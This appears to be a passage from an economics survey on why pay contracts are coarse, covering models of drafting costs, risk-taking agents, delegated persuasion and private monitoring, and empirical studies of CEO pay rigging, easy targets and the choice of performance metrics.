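A contract may also be coarse because precise language takes work. *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) separates two kinds of cost. Front-end costs, such as drafting, arise before the agent acts. Back-end costs, such as collecting evidence for a court, arise afterward and depend on what the agent did.

In this model, the agent has private information about productivity and can choose any action on a continuous scale. The principal decides what evidence each action will leave, then offers a menu of promised actions and payments. The principal can fine the agent heavily, but only with evidence that the agent broke the promise. The evidence costs more for every pair of actions it distinguishes.

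Corrao and colleagues prove that any front-end cost, however small, leads to a contract with finitely many clauses. Perfect precision would have a finite cost, but it is never optimal. Suppose the contract treats all actions within an interval of length *t* alike. Each agent in the interval then acts within about *t* of the ideal, and a small deviation causes a loss proportional to its square. The share of agents in the interval is also proportional to *t*, so splitting the interval yields a gain proportional to *t*³. But the contract must then distinguish every action in the upper half from every action in the lower half, and the number of such pairs, and so the added cost, is proportional to *t*². When *t* is small enough, the cost exceeds the gain. If the gain were *t*³ and the cost 0.01*t*², the principal would not split intervals shorter than 0.01.

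Back-end costs alone, even large ones, do not have this effect. To enforce a promised action, the principal must be able to prove a breach if the agent takes an action he prefers to it. The cost of collecting the evidence for this depends on the promised action, not on the number of other clauses in the contract. A clause that nobody uses adds nothing to the expected cost, so the principal can offer a continuous range of actions.

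Corrao and colleagues use this result to explain why even billion-dollar contracts contain phrases such as "best efforts" and "reasonable care". They use "stakes" to mean how steeply the value of the deal rises with the agent's action. Their upper limit on the number of clauses depends on how fast that slope changes, but not on how steep it is. If every payoff in a deal became ten times larger while drafting costs stayed the same, the limit would rise by up to a factor of ten. The result therefore explains vagueness in large deals only if small deviations from the ideal action cost no more in those deals than in smaller ones.

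The model also differs from the standard moral hazard problem because the agent hides productivity, and the evidence about actions is exact. Corrao and colleagues extend their main results to courts that sometimes make mistakes, but the rate of mistakes is fixed in advance.

### Telling the reasons for coarse pay apart

Any of these reasons could explain why a firm pays a single bonus, but the effect of lower costs or better data would depend on which reason applies.

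| Reason for coarse pay | Change | Effect on the contract |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks the signal | Cheaper processing | None, since design is already free |
| The agent dislikes risk and data are plentiful | More data | The best contract gets closer to pass-fail |
| Sorting data is costly | Cheaper processing | More categories and a lower average wage |
| Watching the agent is costly | Cheaper monitoring | Still one bonus, but more monitoring |
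| Drafting is costly | Cheaper drafting | Potentially more clauses, but always a finite number |

The manufacturers that graded workers more finely when they had better technology fit Li and Yang's explanation best. But firms with better technology may also be better managed in other ways, which could explain the finer grading instead.

The position of the cut-off is another clue to whether the agent chose the measure. In the square-root example, the principal's best two-category rating has its cut-off at 1/6 and leaves the agent with 2*c*. If the agent could move the cut-off to 0, the expected wage would rise from 27*c*² to 32*c*² and the agent would keep 3*c*, provided the principal still wanted to pay for effort. An agent who picks the measure therefore cares less about the number of grades than about how easy it is to get a good one. However, a lenient pass mark does not prove that the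 agent chose it, since a principal who has plenty of data and a risk-averse agent may want one too.

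## What changes with timing, commitment and hidden costs

In the basic game, the agent commits to a signal before the principal offers a contract, and both sides know what each level of effort costs. The problem changes if the agent can still add noise after signing, or knows more than the principal about these costs.

### Noise added after the contract

In *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*, Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020) reverse the order of moves. The principal first offers pay that depends on output. The agent then chooses effort, privately learns how much output to expect, and can take, for free, any gamble that leaves average output unchanged. The principal sees only the final output. For example, a chief executive who learns that earnings will fall short might cut maintenance, which improves this quarter's figures but risks a large loss later.

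Suppose, with invented numbers, that work costs the agent 0.9 and shirking is free.

| Effort | Output 0 | Output 5 | Output 10 | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Shirk | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

If the agent cannot gamble, the principal pays a bonus of 3 after output 10, the best evidence of work, and nothing otherwise. The expected payment is 1.5 and the agent's rent is 0.6.

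This pay schedule is convex, meaning it gets steeper as output rises. The first 5 units earn nothing and the next 5 earn 3. An agent about to produce 5 would earn nothing, but a fair bet between 0 and 10 gives expected pay of 1.5. With the bet, the agent ends up with 10 units 65% of the time after working and 40% of the time after shirking. Working is then worth 0.65 × 3 − 0.9 = 1.05 and shirking is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the agent shirks and gambles.

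The principal can restore the incentive by raising the bonus to 3.6, which brings the expected payment to 2.34. Paying the agent 36% of output costs the same and removes the reason to gamble, because an output of 5 earns 1.8, half of what 10 earns. Paying more than half as much for an output of 5 as for 10 would also prevent gambling, but it would reward an output that is more common when the agent shirks. If an output of 5 earned 2, for example, the expected payment would rise to about 2.43.

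The working version of *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) proves that linear pay is optimal whenever the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability. The agent gambles wherever the pay schedule dips below a straight line between two of its points. This makes the agent's expected pay a concave function of output before the gamble under any schedule, so the principal may as well offer a concave one. Suppose the principal replaces a curved concave schedule with a straight line that pays the same for the lowest output and leaves the agent equally well off. The line pays less for low outputs and more for high ones. Since high output is better evidence of effort, the agent works harder, and the principal keeps part of every extra unit.

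If the principal is risk-averse, the linear contract is the only optimal one. A risk-neutral principal is indifferent between it and some convex contracts, such as the bonus of 3.6 paid only for output 10, because the agent's gambling makes expected pay linear in output.

In the example, the chance to gamble raises the agent's rent from 0.6 to 1.44. The agent would get the same rent by committing in advance to all-or-nothing output, as in Garrett and colleagues' model. But an agent who can gamble later cannot promise to gamble only some of the time. If work cost 1 instead of 0.9, the expected payment would have to be 2.6. That would leave the principal 3.9, less than the 4 that shirking brings in without any payment, so the principal would pay nothing and the agent would get zero. If the agent could commit to gambling only ten times in eleven, the expected payment would fall to 2.5, which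 the principal would be willing to pay, and the agent would keep 1.5.

Linear pay is also expensive if the agent can risk large losses. If the agent in the first example could gamble down to an output of −10, the 36% share would have to be calculated from −10, because payments cannot be negative. The expected payment would then be 5.94, and the principal would no longer pay for effort. Barron and colleagues show that the optimal effort falls towards zero as the possible loss grows.

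If gambling is costly for the agent, the principal can offer somewhat convex pay. With a cost of 0.2 for the bet between 0 and 10, the best contract pays 3.52 for an output of 10 and 1.56 for an output of 5, which lowers the expected payment to about 2.23. If the agent is risk-averse, the schedule must make the agent's utility concave in output. When limited liability doesn't bind, utility is linear up to some output and rises less steeply after that, under fairly general conditions.

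The same mathematics applies to an agent who can move output between dates instead of gambling with it. Under convex pay, a salesperson gains by bunching sales into a short period. Barron and colleagues cite two studies, one by Oyer and one by Larkin, that found salespeople doing this.

### Paying for a procedure the principal cannot see

An agent who cannot change output may still be able to change how it is measured. In *Information Design with Agency* (Bizzotto, Perez-Richet and Vigier, 2020), the principal designs a procedure for producing information, but the agent who is supposed to run it can secretly keep using an old one. For instance, a school might want its teachers to adopt a new grading policy. Switching costs the agent *c*, the old procedure is free, and the principal can base payment only on the messages produced.

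The principal pays after a single message. If that message has probability *p* under the new procedure and *φ* under the old one, its likelihood ratio is *φ*/*p*, so the usual formula gives an expected payment of *c*/(1 − *φ*/*p*). The principal therefore picks the message least common under the old procedure and makes it as common as possible under the new one. The new procedure has to use the same set of messages as the old one. If it could produce a message the old one never produces, *φ* would be zero and the agent would earn no rent.

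The difficulty is that the principal also wants the messages to influence somebody. In an example from Bizzotto and colleagues, a municipality wants the transport ministry to build a new line. The ministry builds only if it thinks the line has at least a 50% chance of being worthwhile, and its initial estimate is 20%. A consultant can run either the usual study, which recommends building half the time but never convinces the ministry, or one that the municipality designs. Suppose switching to the municipality's study costs the consultant 0.24, and the municipality gains 7 from a worthwhile line and 3 from any other.

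If the municipality could see which study the consultant ran, it would choose one that always recommends building when the line is worthwhile and does so a quarter of the time when it isn't. This study would recommend building 40% of the time, and that recommendation would be barely enough to convince the ministry. It would recommend against building 60% of the time, only slightly more often than the usual study, which does so 50% of the time. Because the municipality can't see which study was run, it has to pay the consultant for a recommendation against building, which is the more likely result under the new study.

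| Chance of "build" if the line isn't worthwhile | Chance of "do not build" overall | Payment for "do not build" | Expected payment | Municipality's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.6 | 2.40 | 1.44 | 0.56 |
| 12.5% | 0.7 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The municipality does best with the study in the middle row. This study recommends fewer bad lines than the municipality would like, but it is easier to tell apart from the usual study. The ministry gets better advice as a result. As switching becomes more expensive, the municipality gives up more influence to save on payments, until it prefers the usual study.

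This contract works only because the consultant has just one alternative. In *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion*, Youmbi Fotso, Chen and Zhu (2026) let the intermediary secretly choose any study, at a cost that depends on the study, and let the principal base pay only on what the receiver does. A consultant paid a fee whenever the ministry did not build would then do no research and collect the fee every time.

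Youmbi Fotso and colleagues allow fines as well as payments. The cheapest way to induce a given study then costs the principal the intermediary's outside option plus the cost of the study, minus the value the intermediary places on the outcome. The intermediary earns no rent, for the same reason that a risk-neutral agent earns none in the standard model without limited liability. Hiding the choice of study therefore hurts the principal only by limiting which studies a payment rule can induce. If the intermediary has no stake in the outcome and some payment rule induces the principal's favourite study, the principal loses nothing from the choice being hidden.

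That second condition can be hard to meet. Suppose the consultant doesn't care what the ministry builds, a more informative study always costs more, and the fee depends only on whether the ministry builds. The consultant then chooses a study just strong enough to convince the ministry, because a more convincing one would cost more and lead to fewer recommendations to build. A municipality that wanted stronger evidence could not get it with this kind of fee. Here, hiding the choice of study keeps the advice barely convincing, whereas in Bizzotto and colleagues' example it made the advice more informative than the municipality wanted.

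### Revealing a metric that predicts the cost of a job

In the models so far, the principal knows what each effort costs the agent. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) studies a case where the cost varies from task to task and only the agent sees it. A completed task proves that the agent made the effort, so there is no moral hazard in the strict sense. The principal knows the distribution of costs and offers a price, and the agent accepts any task that costs less than the price.

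The agent also knows of a metric that is correlated with the cost, but the principal does not know the metric exists. Before any particular job comes up, the agent decides whether to reveal it. If the agent does, the principal can verify the metric's value for each job and set a different price for each value. The agent cannot lie about the metric or reveal it only for jobs where its value is favourable.

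Wang and colleagues have online platforms in mind, as well as regulators who evaluate AI systems and may not know what to measure. But in their model every completed task is worth the same to the principal, so the model suits metrics of difficulty better than benchmark scores, which measure quality.

Suppose the agent's cost for a job is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a completed job is worth 1.5 to the principal. At a price *p*, the agent accepts a share *p* of the jobs, so the principal earns *p*(1.5 − *p*) on average and maximizes this by setting a price of 0.75. The agent then gains *p*²/2 on average, or about 0.281. Now suppose the agent can reveal a metric showing whether the cost is above a cut-off.

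| Cut-off | Price for cheaper jobs | Price for costlier jobs | Agent | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.563 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.225 | 0.720 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.313 | 0.688 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.286 | 0.613 |

A cut-off of 0.3 picks out the cheapest jobs, and the principal cuts their price to 0.3. The price of the other jobs rises, but not enough to make up for the agent's loss. With a cut-off of 0.75, the price of the cheaper jobs stays the same and the principal offers 1 for the rest, so the agent can profitably take jobs that were not worth doing before. The principal gains from every metric in the table. Wang and colleagues prove that revealing a metric never hurts the principal.

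Two theorems in the paper generalize the pattern. Under regularity conditions on the distribution of costs, the agent prefers to reveal a metric that separates the costliest jobs from the rest if a completed job is worth more than the highest possible cost, but not too much more. In the example, this means the job's value is between 1 and 2. Above 2, the principal already pays 1 for every job, so a metric could only lower prices. Below 1, the principal would not pay enough to cover the costliest jobs even after identifying them.

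The agent prefers to conceal a metric that separates the very cheapest jobs from the rest if a 1% higher price would get at least 1% more jobs done. The paper gives the example of a university seeking government money. The university would reveal how many low-income students it enrols, since they cost more to teach, but conceal how much it expects to receive from private donors.

Between these extremes, a noisy version of the metric can be better for both sides than no metric. With a cut-off of 2/3, if the agent reveals the metric exactly, the principal pays 2/3 for the cheaper jobs and 1 for the costlier ones, and the agent gets slightly less than by concealing it. The agent could instead replace a random half of the reports with random draws that show "costly" a third of the time, as often as the true metric does.

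| Metric | Agent | Principal |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | 0.281 | 0.563 |
| Revealed exactly | 0.278 | 0.722 |
| Revealed with noise | 0.296 | 0.630 |

The two prices stay the same, but one cheap job in six now gets the higher price. The agent gains more from these jobs than it loses from the costly jobs that noise makes look cheap, which it turns down. The agent again adds noise until any more would make the principal change the contract, here by offering less than 1 after a "costly" report.

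This noise also protects privacy, because nobody can be sure of the true value behind a single report. Wang and colleagues conclude that privacy can have economic value for both sides, even if neither cares about it for its own sake. But the principal must keep a promise not to remove the noise. In the example, a principal who has learned that the metric exists could earn 0.722 instead of 0.630 by collecting it without noise. An agent who expects this would conceal the metric.

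The paper illustrates the model with public data on Uber and Lyft rides in Boston from one week in late November 2018. In the example, a hypothetical rival platform wants to win drivers from Lyft. A driver who switches gives up the Lyft price, which is at most 100 in the data, and each switch is worth 150 to the rival. The metric is ride distance, which has a correlation of about 0.36 with price.

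Drivers in this exercise gain by revealing the distance. Wang and colleagues then replace the distance with a metric that shows only whether the ride is longer than some cut-off. Drivers prefer to conceal this metric when the cut-off is very low and to reveal it when the cut-off is high, as the theorems predict. Some cut-offs are better for drivers than the exact distance, and at some intermediate cut-offs drivers do better still by adding noise.

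These results are calculated from the model and don't come from observing drivers. The paper acknowledges that real platforms already know the distance, and it uses the listed price of a ride to approximate the driver's earnings. In a second exercise, where the rival already has a pricing formula and offers a top-up, drivers gain by revealing Lyft's surge multiplier. That result is harder to interpret because the appendix calculates the top-up a driver needs as Uber's predicted price minus Lyft's, although a driver would need a top-up when Lyft pays more.

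### Working to impress future employers

A metric can also affect effort when no contract depends on it. Many people work hard because good results will help them get a better job, a motive economists call career concerns. In Holmström's 1999 model, output is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and nobody, including the agent, knows the agent's talent. Later employers see the output and pay according to their estimate of talent. They know how hard the agent will work and allow for it, so the expected effort doesn't raise their estimate. The agent still has to work that hard, because employers would mistake the lower output from slacking for a lack of talent.

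Suppose talent and luck are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. Employers then attribute half of any unexpected output to talent, so an extra unit of effort raises the later wage by 0.5. If effort *a* costs *a*²/2, the agent chooses an effort of 0.5.

If employers also see a test score, equal to talent plus an independent error with a variance of 1, they rely less on output to judge talent. They attribute only a third of any unexpected output to talent, so effort falls to 1/3. If the test measured talent perfectly, the agent would make no effort.

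Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole showed in 1999 that a more informative signal can reduce effort in this kind of model. The incentive to work equals the covariance between talent and the score of the performance measure. The score is high when a result is good evidence of extra work. Better information about output can raise this covariance. In the example without the test, effort rises towards 1 as luck becomes less important. Better information about talent alone lowers the covariance.

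Under a performance contract, the same test would help the principal separate effort from talent. By the informativeness principle, this would lower the cost of motivating a risk-averse agent.

An agent who could decide what later employers see might therefore leave out the test. Suppose the current employer also has to compete for the agent and pays the expected output in advance. Without the test, an agent known to make an effort of 0.5 earns 0.5 more at a cost of 0.125, for a net gain of 0.375. With the test, the net gain is only about 0.28. If the current wage did not depend on expected effort, the agent would prefer to include the test, because effort would only be a cost.

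### Evidence that only the principal sees

Better information can also destroy incentives under a contract. In *Better Monitoring . . . Worse Productivity?* (Zhu, 2018), the principal monitors the agent repeatedly, and pay and dismissal depend on the principal's reports, which nobody else can verify. A bonus for good work would fail because the principal could avoid paying it by reporting poor work. Under the best contract, the agent earns a fixed salary and may be dismissed after a "fail" report, on terms that leave the principal equally well off whichever report it makes. Dismissal ends a productive job, and the agent bears the loss.

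Zhu distinguishes two ways evidence can be strong. Evidence with high incentive power can motivate the agent with a small punishment for bad news, while evidence with high statistical power can motivate him with a small punishment on average. Incentive power depends on the difference between the chance of bad news when the agent shirks and the chance when he works, and statistical power depends on the ratio of the two chances. Suppose effort costs 1, and the principal can use a safety alarm, a general impression of the agent, or both.

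| Evidence | Bad news if the agent works | Bad news if the agent shirks | Punishment needed | Average loss to an agent who works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.01 | 0.11 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Impression | 0.40 | 0.60 | 5 | 2.00 |
| Either one | 0.406 | 0.644 | 4.2 | 1.71 |

A principal who sees both alarms and weaker impressions would like to promise to fail the agent only after an alarm. This promise is not credible, because once the contract is in place, the principal loses nothing by reporting "fail", and failing the agent after every bad impression gives the agent more reason to work today. Both sides foresee this excessive harshness, so they agree on a contract with a lower chance of dismissal after a "fail" report. If most of the bad news is weak evidence, the best contract removes the threat of dismissal entirely and the agent makes no effort. Without the impressions, the principal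 could have motivated the agent with little loss.

This result depends on what counts as a credible promise. Zhu notes that better monitoring never makes the outcome worse in earlier models of private monitoring, which used a weaker standard. Under that standard, the principal can stick to ignoring impressions, which Zhu considers implausible. The problem would also disappear if an outsider could verify the evidence, because the contract could then count only an alarm as a failure.

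## Evidence from pay contracts that employees help to write

In the running example, an agent who picks the signal raises expected pay from 0.5 to 0.8 without working any less. Mahzoon and colleagues suggest testing their theory on data from real negotiations. The theory implies that employees with more power over how their performance is measured should have coarser measures and higher pay. If output reveals enough about effort, their effort should also be efficient.

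Pay is coarse when a contract has few distinct payments, even if it uses many statistics. A plan that combines ten statistics into one pass-or-fail score is coarser than a plan that pays a share of profit. A contract with many payment levels would be consistent with the theory, which shows only that two messages are enough for the agent. A coarse contract would not confirm the theory, because the cost of sorting data also leads to coarse pay. Better evidence would be how often an idle employee would have earned the bonus, but researchers cannot observe that directly.

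The rideshare exercise calculated what drivers would prefer, whereas the studies below look at what employers actually paid or promised. Most are about chief executives, because listed companies publish details of their pay.

### Before or after the results

A chief executive can influence a measure before or after the results are known, and the effect on effort can differ greatly between the two. In an invented example, the board can pay a bonus for good profits or for a good stock return. Each turns out well 80% of the time if the executive works and 40% if not, independently of the other. Working costs the executive 0.3.

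| When the board pays | Bonus | Chance of bonus, working | Chance of bonus, shirking | Payoff from working | Payoff from shirking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits are good | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Either is good, which the board did not foresee | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Either is good, as agreed in advance | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the executive can talk the board into using whichever measure did better, the old bonus no longer makes working worthwhile. But if both sides agree on that rule in advance, the board can raise the bonus to restore the incentive, and the executive works and earns twice the original rent. Only the second case resembles the models of signal choice. Pay data alone may not distinguish the two cases, because pay follows the better measure whether or not the board foresaw it.

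### Executives with power over the board

Bebchuk and Fried (2003), in *Executive Compensation as an Agency Problem*, argue that executives influence the directors who set their pay, and reject the assumption that boards bargain hard with executives on behalf of shareholders. In their view, pay is therefore partly a product of the agency problem it is supposed to solve. The outrage that obviously excessive pay would cause limits this influence, but it also gives boards a reason to disguise the excess. Shareholders lose the extra pay, and lose more if the disguised pay weakens incentives.

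Mahzoon and colleagues present their model as consistent with this account, since the agent fully controls the measure. But their principal still sets the bonus in its own interest, whereas a board that favors the executive might choose both a convenient measure and an overly generous bonus. To test the model, researchers would need to study executives who control the measure but not the size of the bonus.

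The two accounts also differ on efficiency. In Mahzoon and colleagues' theorem, the agent takes all the gains but effort is efficient, while Bebchuk and Fried expect managerial power to damage performance. Finding high pay combined with strong incentives would not show which account is right, because *On the relation between managerial power and CEO pay* (Goex and Hemmer, 2020) identifies conditions under which a friendlier board increases both pay and incentives.

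Some economists doubt that executives have so much power. *Executive Compensation and Corporate Governance in the United States* argues that the market determines a meaningful part of their pay and that boards do monitor them. It reports that chief executives lost their jobs more often in the 2000s than in the previous two decades, especially after poor stock performance. It also reports that in 2011, shareholders at more than 98% of large US companies approved executive pay in advisory "say-on-pay" votes.

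### Paying on whichever measure did better

Morse, Nanda and Seru argue in *Are Incentive Contracts Rigged by Powerful CEOs?* (2010; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2011) that powerful chief executives get their boards to base their pay more on the performance measures that turned out better. The executives can do this because they know more than shareholders and because pay contracts are opaque. Morse and colleagues test whether pay follows the better of accounting and stock returns more closely when the chief executive is powerful. They estimate that rigging accounts for at least 10% of the sensitivity of pay to performance. When rigging is one standard deviation above average, the firm's value later falls by 4.8%.

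Wan (2014), in *Incentive Contracts are not Rigged by Powerful CEOs*, replies that almost all firms adjust their contracts this way, including those without powerful chief executives. After Wan controls for the average adjustment, the additional effect of executive power shrinks by 55% and is no longer statistically significant. Wan also objects that newly hired executives often receive large starting packages, which they cannot have obtained by rigging an earlier contract. The results depend on how researchers adjust for industry performance and treat extreme values.

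Morse, Nanda and Seru (2014) reply in *Compensation Rigging by Powerful CEOs* that Wan standardizes the two measures differently, which puts accounting returns 14 percentage points above stock returns. Which measure is better then rarely changes, they say, so a few outliers drive Wan's estimates. They concede that their original paper could have compared firms more extensively, and they add new comparisons that again point to powerful executives. They also argue that if boards were revising contracts for good reasons, firm value would not fall afterward.

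The loss of value is the strongest evidence Morse and colleagues have that the renegotiation is not harmless, although firms that revise contracts may differ in other ways that affect their value. Even if Morse and colleagues are right, their evidence is about executives who benefit from changing the measure afterward. It doesn't show what happens when an executive commits to a noisy measure and the board responds by adjusting the bonus.

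### Easy targets

Abernethy, Kuang and Qin (2015), in *The Influence of CEO Power on Compensation Contract Design*, study options that executives can use only if the firm reaches a performance target. Firms with powerful chief executives set less challenging targets the first time they grant such options. These firms also appear to adopt the options earlier. The study asks whether executives use these plans as camouflage, to make their pay look harder to earn while giving up little of it.

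A target is set before the performance it covers, unlike the reweighting of past results. An easy target could therefore be the kind of noisy signal an agent would choose. In the example above, suppose an easier profit target raises the chance of a bonus to 95% for an executive who works and 70% for one who shirks. The board would have to raise the bonus from 0.75 to 1.2 to keep the executive working. If it leaves the bonus at 0.75, the executive can earn it more easily and has no reason to work. Evidence that powerful executives have easy targets fits both cases, so it does not show whether effort suffers.

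Shareholders may also want easy targets. The American Accounting Association describes theoretical work in which firms prefer low targets because such targets induce the same effort at a lower cost. Similarly, Frick and colleagues find that a lenient pass mark is cheap when data are plentiful and the agent dislikes risk.

### Results just above the target

Executives can still affect reported results after signing their pay contracts. *Compensation goals and firm performance* (Bennett, Bettis and colleagues, 2016) examines 5,810 grants that 974 large US firms made to their chief executives between 1998 and 2012. Each grant depended on an accounting goal, most often for earnings per share. The researchers subtract the target from the reported result and find a jump in the distribution at zero, with many more firms beating their targets by a little than missing them by a little. In a separate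 regression, a goal in a narrow range of results raises by 20% the probability that another firm's result falls in that range.

Firms that just beat an earnings-per-share goal spend less on research than firms that just miss, and they have higher abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments that can move income between years. Firms that just beat a profit goal spend less on sales and administration. *Compensation Goals and Firm Performance* (Gopalan 2017), a later summary of the research, reports no bunching at sales goals, where a shortfall is harder to make up. It also reports none at goals that depend on how other companies perform, since executives don't know those results until the period ends.

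Bennett and colleagues warn that their comparisons are not causal, because firms that meet their goals may differ from those that miss. Some executives may also work harder when close to a goal, but the accruals and spending cuts suggest that extra effort isn't the whole explanation.

The bunching is mainly a problem for the commitment assumption in the theory of signal choice, because an executive who can shift income between years can change how the measure works after signing. The bunching is also stronger when a grant depends on a single metric, because an executive with several goals who aims to just beat one may overshoot another. This gives executives a reason to prefer a single metric even if it does not make their effort more expensive to induce.

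A typical grant pays nothing below a threshold, then increasing amounts up to a maximum. Most grants have no jump in pay at the target, but Bennett and colleagues find other reasons for executives to land just above it. Better results lead to higher targets later, and boards are more likely to dismiss chief executives who fall short.

### Who chooses an executive's metrics?

CEO pay contracts have become much more complicated. Albuquerque, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *Complexity of CEO Compensation Packages*, score contracts at 1,307 US firms from 2006 to 2019, giving points for each type of pay, performance measure and measurement period, and for comparisons with other firms. The scores doubled over the period. One might expect simple contracts instead if executives wanted coarse pay and had the power to get it.

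Features of the firm and the executive explain some of the complexity of executive pay contracts. Adding outside influences, such as pay consultants, institutional investors and the contracts of similar firms, improves the model's fit by more than 50%. More complex contracts are also associated with worse later performance, though the researchers do not claim that complexity causes it. The association is weaker when the metrics in a contract tend to move together.

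A short list of metrics does not show that the executive chose them, because investors have sometimes asked for simpler pay too. Albuquerque and colleagues report that Credit Suisse responded to such requests by replacing 28 metrics for its top executives with a few tied to the whole bank's performance. Holmström, whose informativeness principle is often used to justify adding metrics, also called for simpler pay plans in his 2016 Nobel address.

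*Beyond ESG* (Gantchev, Giannetti and Hober, 2026) gives more direct evidence about who influences the choice of metrics. It classifies the metrics in chief executives' contracts at 10,636 firms in 34 countries from 2011 to 2021. Firms tend to add metrics after many shareholders vote against executive pay. They also copy the metrics of companies treated as their peers by Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises shareholders on how to vote.

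Similar companies might use the same metrics because they face the same problems. To separate this explanation from the influence of ISS, Gantchev and colleagues compare companies that barely qualify as peers with nearly identical ones that barely miss. Firms more closely follow the metrics of the companies that qualify. Using the same comparison, Gantchev and colleagues also find that adding metrics increases support in pay votes and reduces the number of shareholder proposals. High approval in these votes is therefore weak evidence that a contract gives good incentives, because boards may have picked the metrics to win approval.

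Firms often add environmental and social metrics in areas where they have recently done well, which is what an executive who wanted pay that is easy to earn would prefer. But Gantchev and colleagues find that doing well on these metrics raises total pay only slightly. They also find little effect on overall environmental and social performance. Their data do not include the weight on each metric, so they cannot show how much an added metric changes incentives.

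*ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation* (Agarwal, Gómez and colleagues, 2025) is more favorable to boards. After firms add environmental, social or governance metrics to pay contracts, the expected sensitivity of pay to standard metrics falls by about 20% and the firms' ratings in these areas improve. IE University's summary of the research, *The Hidden Trade-Off in ESG Incentives*, adds that total pay does not change, which would be surprising if executives had chosen the metrics to enrich themselves. Gantchev and colleagues may have reached different results partly because they used news about each firm instead of ratings.

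The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Short-Term Incentive Metrics* (2026) covers annual bonus plans at 1,500 US companies from 2018 to 2025. Plans with more metrics tend to pay out more than the market median, but the companies' stock returns are not clearly better. This is weak evidence against the prediction that coarser measures are better for the agent, because the number of metrics is a poor guide to how coarse they are. Adding metrics also would not by itself raise the average payout. If a firm divides a bonus among four goals instead of one, and each has an 80% chance of being met, the average payout is still 80% of the maximum. For the average to rise, the added goals would have to be easier, or the firms that use more goals would have to perform better on the goals they set.

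Evidence on executives' influence over their performance measures is mixed. *The use of nonfinancial performance measures in CEO bonus compensation* finds that firms with powerful chief executives use non-financial measures less, especially when the pay committee monitors weakly. Other researchers find that powerful executives have more non-financial targets. In any case, a non-financial measure may be more or less noisy than a financial one.

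The closest evidence on choosing a noisy measure in advance comes from pay based on a company's stock return relative to other companies. Ma, Shin and Wang (2019), in *rTSR*, find that 60% of firms with such pay name specific peers, while 40% use a stock index. An index is usually noisier. For example, an airline's return relative to the whole market still depends on fuel prices, whereas comparing it with other airlines would remove much of that effect. But it is unclear from the choice of an index who asked for it. The noise also may not benefit a risk-averse executive, since the extra pay may only make up for the extra risk.

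### Car dealerships, where the employer chooses

*Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (Gibbs and colleagues, 2004) studies bonus contracts for managers at car dealerships, using data on how risky each performance measure is, how much it distorts the manager's priorities and how easily the manager can manipulate it. Employers appear to base the main bonus on the best available measure by these standards. They use second and third bonuses to encourage cooperation and discourage manipulation, and discretionary bonuses and promotions seem to serve similar purposes.

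This is roughly what the standard theory predicts when the employer chooses the measure, although managers also have several bonuses because they have several tasks. The study does not compare these managers with others who chose their own measures, so it can't show what difference the choice makes. If managers with more bargaining power had noisier measures for their main bonus, and employers paid larger bonuses to make up for it, the evidence would be much closer to the theory.

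### Football contracts in England and the United States

Contracts in American football's National Football League are often extremely detailed and tie pay to many individual and team results. In soccer's English Premier League, pay often depends on something coarser, such as whether a player reaches a certain number of goals. Mahzoon and colleagues suggest that bargaining power might explain the difference, since European clubs compete more for players, which may give players more power over the terms.

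The paper calls these casual observations and offers no contract data, so the comparison is a conjecture. The sports differ in other ways that could matter. American football consists of separate plays, which makes it easier to record what each player did. The NFL also limits each team's spending on players, and its rules count a bonus toward that limit differently depending on whether the player reached the same mark the previous season. Clubs therefore have a reason to write detailed bonuses even if players have no say over the measure.

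Competition among clubs may also fit the model poorly, because it raises what a player could earn elsewhere, which the model sets at zero. A player with good offers could ask for a higher fixed salary without caring how the club measures performance. A better test would compare players in the same league and position who had different numbers of offers, and check whether those with more offers had coarser bonuses as well as higher salaries.
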